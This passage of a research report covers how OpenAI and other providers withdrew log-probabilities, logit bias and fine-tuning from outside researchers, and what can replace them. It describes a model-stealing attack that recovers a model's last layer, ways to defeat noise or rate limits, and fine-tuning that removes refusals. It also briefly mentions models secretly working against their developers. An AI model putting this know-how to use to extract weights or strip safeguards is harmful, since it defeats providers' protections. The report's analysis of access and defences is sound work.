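The motive for the next restriction is much clearer. In November 2023, Carlini and colleagues built a working method for recovering a model's last layer. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, then waited the standard 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper came out on March 11.

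OpenAI kept logit bias but stopped it from affecting the reported log-probabilities. In the three-token example, a bias of 2 on "hill" raised its probability from 9.0% to 42.2%. Before the change, the API would have reported the new log-probability, −0.86. Afterwards, it would have reported the original, −2.41, even though the model would still have written "hill" 42.2% of the time. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now* describes this behaviour and dates it to March 3. The user had been giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear in the list, as the theory-of-mind researchers had done with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

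This separation could have created a worse leak. If a customer forced the model to write an unlikely token and the API returned that token's original log-probability, each call would directly reveal one hidden value. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI masks the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20, which would prevent this leak.

OpenAI also began showing more of the distribution. According to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the API by then returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position instead of five. This was arguably an improvement for most customers, who wanted to know how confident the model was in its answer.

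OpenAI did not record the March 3 change in its changelog, and both entries for that month concern a different product. The evidence for the motive is the timing and a statement by Carlini and colleagues that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. The researchers were well placed to know, because most of them worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and they had discussed possible defences with the affected companies.

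They considered several other defences, most of which would have cost customers or providers more:

| Defence | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Customers can no longer change any token's score | Some customers need it to control a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Customers can forbid a token but not promote one | It supports only some of the uses of logit bias |
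| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Customers can use either feature alone | The attack remains possible at about ten times the cost |
| Add noise to the logits | Small random errors hide the pattern | The model may become less useful |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | An outsider gets fewer values than the hidden dimension | The provider must track queries across all accounts, which threatens privacy |
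| Add false dimensions to the last layer | The model appears wider than it is | The additions must be large enough to look real but too small to affect predictions |
| Rebuild the last layer | A non-linear step breaks the pattern | The new layer is very large and inefficient |
| Look for suspicious queries | The provider blocks accounts that seem to be attacking | Attackers can often evade such checks |

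After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, Google and OpenAI both restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. The researchers explain that this made the attack considerably more expensive, but not impossible. The restriction was a proportionate response, but it also removed the cheap way to recover a model's full output distribution.

### Log-probabilities and reasoning models

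OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Its reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since then, according to a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Another customer started the thread after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and losing log-probabilities, which they had used to judge how far to trust answers drawn from documents. For GPT-5 models, the API returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

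GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on November 13, 2025, did not reason unless the customer asked it to. With reasoning off, it returned log-probabilities, although OpenAI had not announced this. Later models were less reliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four of them in spring 2026:

| Model | Log-probability of the written token | With one token listed per position | With two or more listed |
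|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned | Returned | Returned (tested up to five) |
| GPT-5.2 | Returned | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Returned | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Returned | Returned | Server error |

Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These errors look more like faults than policy. When OpenAI deliberately blocks a request, the API normally returns a message that the model doesn't support the option or that the customer isn't allowed to use it. Here it returned a general error message that the customer could try again. Even so, a researcher couldn't plan a long experiment around an unannounced feature that worked differently from one model to the next.

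OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, did not support log-probabilities. Customers also couldn't set the temperature or top_p, or turn reasoning off. The same restrictions apply to GPT-6.2, released on November 17. In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI tells customers to delete these settings from their requests and to replace the reasoning level "none" with "low". It gives no reason for the restrictions there or in its statement about Astra.

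One possible alternative is OpenAI's Decisions API, which launched in beta on October 6, 2026, and became generally available on October 22. It uses GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, to answer up to 400 questions about a text or image in one request. OpenAI calls the results typed answers, meaning they have a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. The launch notes mention speed, image inputs and discounts, but not probabilities, so there is no basis for treating the service as a replacement.

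### Why reasoning models might return no log-probabilities

OpenAI hides most of what its reasoning models write before they answer. Morris and colleagues had reconstructed hidden prompts from next-token distributions. Hidden reasoning also comes before the answer, so the answer's log-probabilities could in principle reveal part of it. The Morris method used the full distribution, however, and log-probabilities for 20 tokens contain much less information.

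GPT-5.1 fits the explanation that OpenAI withheld log-probabilities to protect hidden reasoning, because it returned them only when there was no hidden trace. GPT-6 Astra fits it too. Astra always reasons, so if OpenAI never returns log-probabilities after hidden reasoning, Astra can't return any, and the company would not have needed a new policy for it. But the same user who described the masking reported that GPT-5's chat version, which did not reason, returned no log-probabilities either. Protecting hidden reasoning may therefore be part of the explanation, but it can't account for every case.

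Competitors are another possible concern. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. If the student sees only the teacher's text, training reduces

$$-\log q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability the student gives to the token $j$ that the teacher wrote. If the student also sees the teacher's probabilities $p_i$, training can reduce

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

After "Once upon a", the text would usually give the student only the word "time", while a single call that returned probabilities would also give it the teacher's probabilities for "midnight" and "hill". Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes copying a model more expensive, but a competitor can still train on the text.

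OpenAI had a general interest in preventing distillation. In its technical report on GPT-4, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's design, as Carlini and colleagues note. Finlayson and colleagues likewise suggested that providers might withhold the full distribution to avoid helping competitors. Neither source explains why the reasoning models return no log-probabilities. In March 2024, OpenAI raised the number of tokens with visible log-probabilities from five to 20, which it would have had little reason to do if distillation had been its main worry. Its concern might have grown later, once it was selling reasoning models that were harder to match.

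A third possibility is that OpenAI wanted to prevent further model stealing. Carlini and colleagues warned that a freely adjustable temperature could also leak logits over a series of queries, and OpenAI removed temperature and log-probabilities from Astra together. But the company may have wanted fewer settings to support, or found that changing the temperature made long reasoning worse. The available evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

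Testing GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, two cheaper models, could help narrow down the possible explanations, because customers can still turn reasoning off in both. If these models returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, that would support the explanation based on hidden reasoning. If the API rejected the request with a clear message, OpenAI would more likely be withdrawing the feature for some other reason.

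### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

For most of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI expanded fine-tuning. It made fine-tuning available for GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and for GPT-4o in August. In October it launched tools for training its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones, so any objection it had to distillation did not extend to its own platform. It added preference fine-tuning in December, fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and reinforcement fine-tuning on May 7, 2025.

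Exactly a year later, OpenAI began to close the service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access immediately. On July 2, 2026, OpenAI also excluded organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A research group that finished an experiment in April and spent May and June writing it up would have lost access. Remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

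Existing fine-tuned models run only as long as OpenAI serves their base models, and OpenAI is retiring those too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set September 28, 2026, as the last day for babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, were due to close on October 23. An email that customers posted in OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* confirms that the October date also applied to fine-tuned versions, including those of babbage-002 and davinci-002.

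At least some of these shutdowns took place on schedule. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) states that o3-mini and o4-mini had already closed on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed any of the September or October models as upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the others also closed on time. This evidence is weaker than a direct report, particularly for babbage-002 and davinci-002.

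The loss of o4-mini probably ended reinforcement fine-tuning about ten weeks before the official end date. It was the only model that supported this method, as a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* also pointed out.

A user's list in *Deprecation notice* shows that the other models customers could still fine-tune in mid-2026 came from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lines. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both lines and their fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will therefore have about eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

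OpenAI gave three months' notice of these closures, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement when safety or legal compliance requires it, but OpenAI did not say that either applied here.

These dates also affect log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues obtained lists of 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which are among the last OpenAI models known to return them consistently. GPT-5.1 is due to shut down on April 1, 2027. TecAdmin reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had no shutdown date as of early December, but customers found log-probabilities unreliable on both.

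### OpenAI's explanation for closing fine-tuning

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to customers. Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing AI-written code, quotes OpenAI as saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better than earlier ones at following instructions and formats. In another part of the email, which a customer posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI announces that it is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform" and gives the January deadline.

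This explanation is plausible for ordinary business use. Many companies fine-tuned models to write in a certain style or return data in a fixed format, and a better model may need only a clear prompt to do the same. The explanation doesn't apply to researchers, who fine-tuned models to find out what training does to them.

The explanation also doesn't fully account for what businesses wanted. OpenAI never let customers fine-tune GPT-5.5, so they couldn't compare a fine-tuned version with the ordinary one. Demand for the fine-tuning service might have fallen because newer models no longer needed it, or because the service offered only old models. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) also argues that developers increasingly train their models for a few uses and for their own harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Customers with other uses might then need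 to adapt the models more, not less.

Cost is another reasonable explanation. OpenAI promised to run fine-tuned models until it retired their base models, so each new fine-tuned model gave customers a reason to want an old base model kept running. Closing the fine-tuning service first would make it easier to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI announced their retirement five months later. Without offering any inside information, a user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guesses that the company wanted to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* blames a shortage of computer chips.

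OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it closed the service because of harmful fine-tuning, and the chronology makes that explanation less likely. The company had known since 2023 that a few hundred examples could remove most of GPT-4's refusals, because Zhan and colleagues had worked with OpenAI and reported their results. It still opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o to all API customers in August 2024, and it added reinforcement fine-tuning in May 2025, about three months after Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment. When it began to close the service, it gave active customers eight more months, which would be a long time to leave an urgent safety problem open.

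Safety could still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI had to screen training files, test every fine-tuned model and deal with customers whose jobs failed those tests, which made the service more expensive to run. Shutting out new organisations first also kept out people OpenAI knew little about, but this is a normal way to wind down any product, so it isn't evidence of a safety motive.

The closure applies to self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI earlier offered a separate programme in which its researchers worked with selected customers to train custom models. That programme isn't in the published timeline, so a large customer may still be able to arrange something similar, though an outside research group is unlikely to have that option.

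### Other providers

Anthropic never offered logit bias, as Carlini and colleagues note, so its models were not vulnerable to their attack and the company had nothing to withdraw in March 2024. Outsiders therefore never had this way of measuring Claude's full distribution, so the lack of a withdrawal does not indicate a more open policy.

Google restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities but continued to return log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues later obtained 20 at a time from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Availability depended on the interface, however. Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, requested them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and received an unknown-field error. Someone replying on Google's forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. A failed request through one interface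 is therefore weak evidence that a provider has withdrawn a feature from the model.

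## What the withdrawals stopped and what can replace the lost access

When developers withdrew these features, some research became impossible and some became much more expensive. Other work continued on open-weight models, but researchers can no longer use it to answer questions about any particular closed model.

### Experiments that broke

In early 2024, a researcher was testing how much OpenAI's models could infer about an essay's author from the text. The researcher's program sent a model the essay, asked a question such as whether the author was male or female, and read the probability of each one-word answer. In March the program stopped working because logit bias no longer affected the log-probabilities that the API returned. OpenAI had emailed some customers about the change but had not announced it publicly.

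The same project had already lost access once. The researcher had started with a completion endpoint and moved to the chat service when OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens outside the top few. The project could continue because the top few tokens nearly always included the possible answers. The researcher complained that the March change had made some research much harder, and had heard of no attempt to steal weights that the change would have prevented. This is weak evidence that the change was unnecessary, since thieves have no reason to publicise their attempts. On reflection, the researcher partly accepted that it had been right to report the weakness, and mainly blamed OpenAI for the lack of notice.

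Other customers ran into the same limit. In the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a user asks for the probabilities of chosen labels such as "Art" and "Sports", and another replies that OpenAI has disabled the logit-bias method for getting them. A list of the top 20 tokens is enough if there are only a few labels and the model assigns each a fairly high probability, but it fails when the label of interest is improbable.

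Fine-tuning research lost access to whole models. Qi and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhan and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4, but OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of both for removal on October 23, 2026. If those shutdowns went ahead, as seems likely, nobody outside the company can repeat either experiment. Researchers can still score the saved replies with a better judge, but they can't run new prompts on the fine-tuned models.

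Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in an open-weight Qwen model nearly disappeared when they removed the default system prompt. An active OpenAI customer could test whether different system prompts have a similar effect on GPT-4o, but only until January 6, 2027, when OpenAI will stop accepting the new fine-tuning jobs this would require.

Studies that nobody attempted are harder to document. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve researchers, all of them mainly academics. Seven said access could decide whether they pursued a project. One said that a project about how models respond to fine-tuning basically couldn't happen without a practical way to fine-tune. Another described an academic lab passing over entire projects in favour of others with fewer obstacles.

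These interviews took place before most of the withdrawals, so they show that access influences which projects researchers choose, but not how many projects the withdrawals ended. Researchers have probably since given up on some studies of OpenAI's newest models, but abandoned studies leave no publications to count, so any figure would be a guess.

### The price of sampling

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can still estimate the probability of a reply by requesting many replies and counting. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing the reply at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the researcher needs

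$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Seeing a reply once says little about how common it is. The relative standard error of the estimate, which is its typical error as a share of the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad \text{so an error of 10\% requires} \qquad n = \frac{100(1-p)}{p}.$$

| True probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
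|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 100 million |

Sampling is therefore a fair substitute for studying common answers, as in many calibration studies, but a poor one for studying rare behaviour, which safety researchers often want to measure. Suppose one wording of a request has a 0.01% chance of producing a certain answer and another has a 0.012% chance. Even with a million samples of each, the expected difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the researcher couldn't reliably tell which wording was more likely to produce the answer. If the answer were a single token and the API returned its log-probability, two calls would show the difference.

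The cost of sampling depends mostly on the length of the prompt and the reply. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 102 million very short calls to a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512, or $5 per million. A realistic prompt might be longer, say 500 tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, a million samples would then cost $500. Repeating this for the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, would cost $220,000, while reading one log-probability for each request would cost about 22 cents.

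Sampling costs even more with a reasoning model. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before every answer, at an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, a million samples of a single request would cost another $10,000. Log-probabilities could reduce this expense but not remove it, because the researcher would still have to average over many reasoning traces. Each run would provide a probability instead of a yes or no, so a few dozen runs might be enough if most traces gave the rare answer a probability near 0.01%.

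Some measurements also required sampling even when log-probabilities were available. A harmful reply can take countless forms, and researchers can't add up the probabilities of all of them from a list of top tokens. To estimate how often a model wrote one, they already had to sample its replies long before OpenAI restricted anything.

### Why sampling cannot score a long text

Replacing prompt scoring with sampling would take more samples than a researcher could buy. The grammatical sentence in the earlier example had a log-probability of −22.1, or about one in four billion. A researcher would need about 12 billion samples for a good chance of seeing it once, and about 74 times as many for its ungrammatical counterpart. If the tokens of a 500-token book passage have an average log-probability of −2, the passage has a total of −1,000, or a probability of about 1 in $10^{434}$, so sampling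 would effectively never produce it.

The researcher could instead work through the passage one token at a time, giving the model the text so far and counting how often it continues with the right token. This avoids estimating the tiny product of all the token probabilities, but Min-K% needs the least likely tokens, which take the most samples to measure. A token with a log-probability of −9 takes about 810,000 samples for a 10% error. In a 500-token passage, the least likely fifth is 100 tokens, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

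Even this slow method needs a completion endpoint, because a chat model would reply to the passage instead of continuing it. If the researcher tells a chat model to continue the passage word for word, the count measures how the model follows that instruction. A model that had memorised the book might refuse on copyright grounds, and hidden reasoning would come between the passage and the continuation. Taking more samples would make the count more precise but would not fix these problems.

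The table sorts the main research uses by what remains possible on a closed model that offers no log-probabilities, logit bias or fine-tuning.

| Research use | What an outsider can still do | Result of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for a book or benchmark in the training data with Min-K% or the order test | Run the tests on open-weight models | Impossible on the closed model |
| Comparing the probabilities of sentence pairs | Ask the model which sentence is better, which measures something else | Impossible on the closed model |
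| Recovering the last layer or the number format | Nothing, with the methods described here | Impossible on the closed model |
| Calibration on short answers | Count repeated samples, or ask for a stated confidence | Dearer |
| Detecting lies through follow-up questions | Use only the words "yes" and "no" | Possible, but usually less accurate |
| Detecting silent changes | Sample prompts with tied tokens, unless reasoning hides the first token | Dearer, and sometimes impossible |
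| Studying how training changes behaviour | Train an open-weight model | Moved |

### Open-weight models and rented training

Open-weight models restore every lost feature and add access to the internals. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and academics already relied on them before the withdrawals. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers published since 2020. Of the 18 by academic researchers, ten studied only open models and five worked only through an API. Researchers at companies mostly studied their employers' models.

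Some kinds of findings transfer to closed models better than others, and attacks transfer relatively well. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through calculations on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Testing the attacks on the closed models makes this evidence convincing, and it requires only text access.

How often an effect occurs in an open-weight model is a poor guide to how often it occurs in a closed one. Emergent misalignment was much rarer in an open-weight Qwen model than in GPT-4o, and in Fraser and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction from the open-weight models. Researchers can use open-weight models to establish that an effect occurs in language models and to suggest why, but they have to test a particular closed model to find out how often it occurs there.

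Some questions about a model cannot be answered by studying a different one. Learning that a Llama model was trained on a certain novel does not show whether GPT-6 was, and studying Llama cannot show whether a reseller is serving the real GPT-6.

The weakness of open models was a further obstacle in 2023. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees studied how models keep track of variables, as when a user says that "x" will stand for a certain word. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so the researcher wondered whether the open model's internal mechanisms were worth studying. Developers have since released open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. This has reduced the obstacle, but larger models are also harder for a university to run and train.

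Fine-tuning services for open-weight models help with the last problem. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes one such service, Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines. Customers write their own training procedure, which the company's servers carry out, and can download the resulting LoRA adapter. The interface supports supervised fine-tuning, preference training and most kinds of reinforcement learning. Because each customer trains only a small adapter, Thinking Machines can process many customers' requests together, which lowers the cost.

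Tinker is better for researchers than OpenAI's service was in most respects. Its customers design the training themselves, whereas Fraser and colleagues couldn't find out how OpenAI trained their models. But Tinker trains only LoRA corrections. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning, so a result from Tinker may depend on LoRA. Tinker also can't train GPT-6 or Claude.

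### Credits and special permission

Company programmes for researchers mostly offer money. OpenAI subsidises API use for research, and Mozilla found similar schemes at other developers. Free credits would cover many of the sampling costs above. A doctoral student who developed evaluations told Bucknall and Trager that the API could get quite expensive without credits, especially for statistically significant results. But credits don't bring back retired models or restore prompt scoring, which no number of samples can replace.

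Developers can also withdraw a researcher's account. Mozilla found that developers enforcing their terms could suspend researchers who were evaluating a model or looking for weaknesses in it, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. Fraser and colleagues received a milder response, a warning, for sending benchmark questions about politics.

Informal permission used to be easier to get, according to commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026. They say OpenAI gave outsiders access to the GPT-4 base model in about 2023 in response to little more than a message. They believe unreleased models are now much harder to get access to and may even require government approval. These are recollections, but several commenters agreed on the main points.

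The essay argues that outsiders should have access to the same models as the developers' own staff. It ranks the lack of fine-tuning as the least serious of five gaps, after problems such as models that companies never release. That ranking concerns people who use models to work faster. A commenter replied that fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's reply are much more important to people who study models. The commenter is right about the research this report covers. A linguist can't directly measure a model's grammar without log-probabilities, even though a better model may write the linguist's code.

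### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the first results from October 15. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

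METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

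Most evaluators will get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with an agreement with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, depending on the task. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, which can reveal far more than log-probabilities.

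However, the terms are narrower than the September promise. AI safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of that promise. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of organisations. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

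Independence is a separate concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

These programmes could provide better evidence about a company's own safety claims than the old API features ever did. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether training rewarded a model for secretly working against its developers, with access to training data and unreleased models that no paying customer had. But the programmes admit only a few selected teams to work on agreed questions. They offer nothing to a linguist, an author who suspects that a model was trained on her books, or a doctoral student with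 an odd idea about generalisation. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment using a service open to any customer. An agreed assessment would probably not have included their experiment, because nobody yet knew about the effect.

Other researchers also can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work. Zvi mentions that OpenAI has released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Without prompt scoring, outsiders can't check such figures.

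European rules might widen access a little. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* says that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators are supposed to get versions of a model with minimal safeguards. This would solve a problem that Qi, Fraser and their colleagues all faced, by separating the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it. It would apply to official evaluations, though, and a model with fewer safeguards doesn't necessarily return log-probabilities. Access has been uneven in practice. According to the same discussion, METR got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its evaluation, while Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable without the filters that restrict AI research.

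| Replacement | What it restores | Who can use it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | All three features, and the internals | Anyone with the hardware | Facts about a particular closed model |
| Tinker | Flexible training, with LoRA only | Customers without their own hardware | Closed models, full fine-tuning |
| Research credits | The budget for repeated sampling | Researchers whom a company accepts | Prompt scoring, fine-tuning, retired models |
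| Embedded evaluation | Some internals, training data and unreleased models | A few organisations chosen by the company | Open-ended research, repetition by others |

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on inputs and outputs can't support strong conclusions. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

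They illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With text alone, the auditor can compare many answers to conservative and liberal users and still miss the topic where the answers differ. With access to the internals, the auditor can test whether the model's activations distinguish the two kinds of user. If no classifier can tell the users apart from those activations, the model has little basis for treating them differently.

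Fine-tuning access also helps auditors, because safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an auditor who can only prompt it doesn't know whether it lacks the knowledge. Fine-tuning the model gives the auditor a much better chance of finding out. This matters even if the company never sells fine-tuning, because someone may steal the weights and fine-tune them.

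Bucknall and Trager make a more limited recommendation, that developers offer sufficiently trusted researchers a "research API" with visible logits, supervised fine-tuning, stable versions and clear information about each model. They also ask for model families, sets of models that differ in only one respect, such as size. OpenAI once sold most of these features, in some form, to any customer. Stable versions would have kept GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available for research, and a model family would have let Betley and colleagues test whether size explained the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

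### The case for restricting it

The argument from theft is that a developer should act before anyone publishes an attack, because it can't know in advance what a feature will reveal. OpenAI offered logit bias and log-probabilities together for years before Carlini and colleagues showed that the combination exposed the last layer. Outsiders later found unadvertised uses for a plain list of 20 log-probabilities, such as detecting a number format. Attack methods also improve, and a developer can't take back what an attacker has already recorded.

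Distillation is a broader concern because it doesn't require a flaw in the API. A competitor could collect probabilities while posing as an ordinary customer. The money a developer loses this way would otherwise have paid for the next model or for safety work.

Misuse is the strongest reason to restrict fine-tuning. An individual could do only limited damage with a GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to stop refusing requests, but removing refusals from a model that could help design a pathogen would be far more dangerous. Screening the training data has not reliably prevented users from removing refusals. A developer that can't make fine-tuning safe may reasonably decide not to sell it.

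*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports plain text access, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor who queries the deployed product sees what users will experience, including the effects of filters, which is what matters for many questions about harm.

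These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Casper, Bucknall and their colleagues mostly ask for deeper access for auditors and trusted researchers, while the dangers come mainly from giving it to anonymous customers. Finlayson and colleagues, however, defend access to log-probabilities for every customer. The disagreement is about whether access for a selected group is enough, and who should select that group.

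### Rate limits, noise and vetting

A rate limit would work well against the known method of theft. If each researcher could make 100,000 calls a month, the 102 million needed to recover the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take 85 years. The same allowance would cover seven benchmark audits each month of the size Oren and colleagues ran, at 12,550 passages each. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need only about a month, so the provider would have to verify its customers' identities.

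The limit is less effective against distillation, because a competitor who requested 100,000 replies of 500 tokens each month would still get probabilities at 50 million positions. The limit does nothing to prevent harmful fine-tuning, which takes only one small job.

Adding noise to log-probabilities is more promising than it first appears. Carlini and colleagues worried that noise in the logits would make a model less useful, but a provider could add noise only to the reported values and leave the model's replies unchanged. If each reported log-probability had a random error of about 0.05, the error in the difference between two ten-token sentences would be about 0.22, too small to reverse a difference of 4.3. In a calibration study, a probability of 70% would typically be reported as between 67% and 74%, and the errors would mostly average out over many questions.

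The same noise would defeat the test for number formats, which needs values accurate to 0.00001, and obscure the small singular values that reveal the exact hidden dimension. An attacker could repeat each query and average the results, but cutting the error to a hundredth would take 10,000 repetitions. The provider could also make averaging useless by returning the same error every time for the same query. An attacker might still vary the prompts slightly or settle for an approximate matrix. Noise would also barely hinder distillation, since a student model can average out small errors during training.

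Prompt scoring needs this protection more than a top-20 list does, because it gives the log-probability of any token the user chooses. At one value per call, a researcher could find a hidden dimension of 4,096 with about 17 million calls, without logit bias. Returning only the total for a whole passage wouldn't prevent this, because the user could score the passage with and without its last token and subtract one total from the other.

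Vetting addresses all three dangers because it excludes most people who would steal, copy or misuse a model. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already trust employees with far more than an auditor would need, and that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from one another. Auditors could work under contracts and penalties like those in finance. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* estimates that giving access to one outsider for every five employees who have it need not raise the total risk much. The same commenter expects companies to build safer fine-tuning interfaces anyway, so they can rely less on trusting their own staff. Similarly, Redwood Research values Tinker because it lets users train a model without direct access to it.

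The weakness of vetting is that the company usually decides who passes. It has little reason to admit a researcher trying to show that it trained on pirated books, and someone without a well-known employer may never get a reply. An independent body could choose the researchers instead. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, includes independent researchers as well as evaluation companies in its work on secure access to closed models, so the idea is at least under discussion.

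Some experiments can be run without the researcher seeing any log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. A developer could run Oren and colleagues' order test this way and return a single p-value, which would reveal almost nothing about the last layer and would be useless for distillation. Outsiders would have to trust that the developer had run the right code on the right model, though evaluators who already work inside the company could check this.
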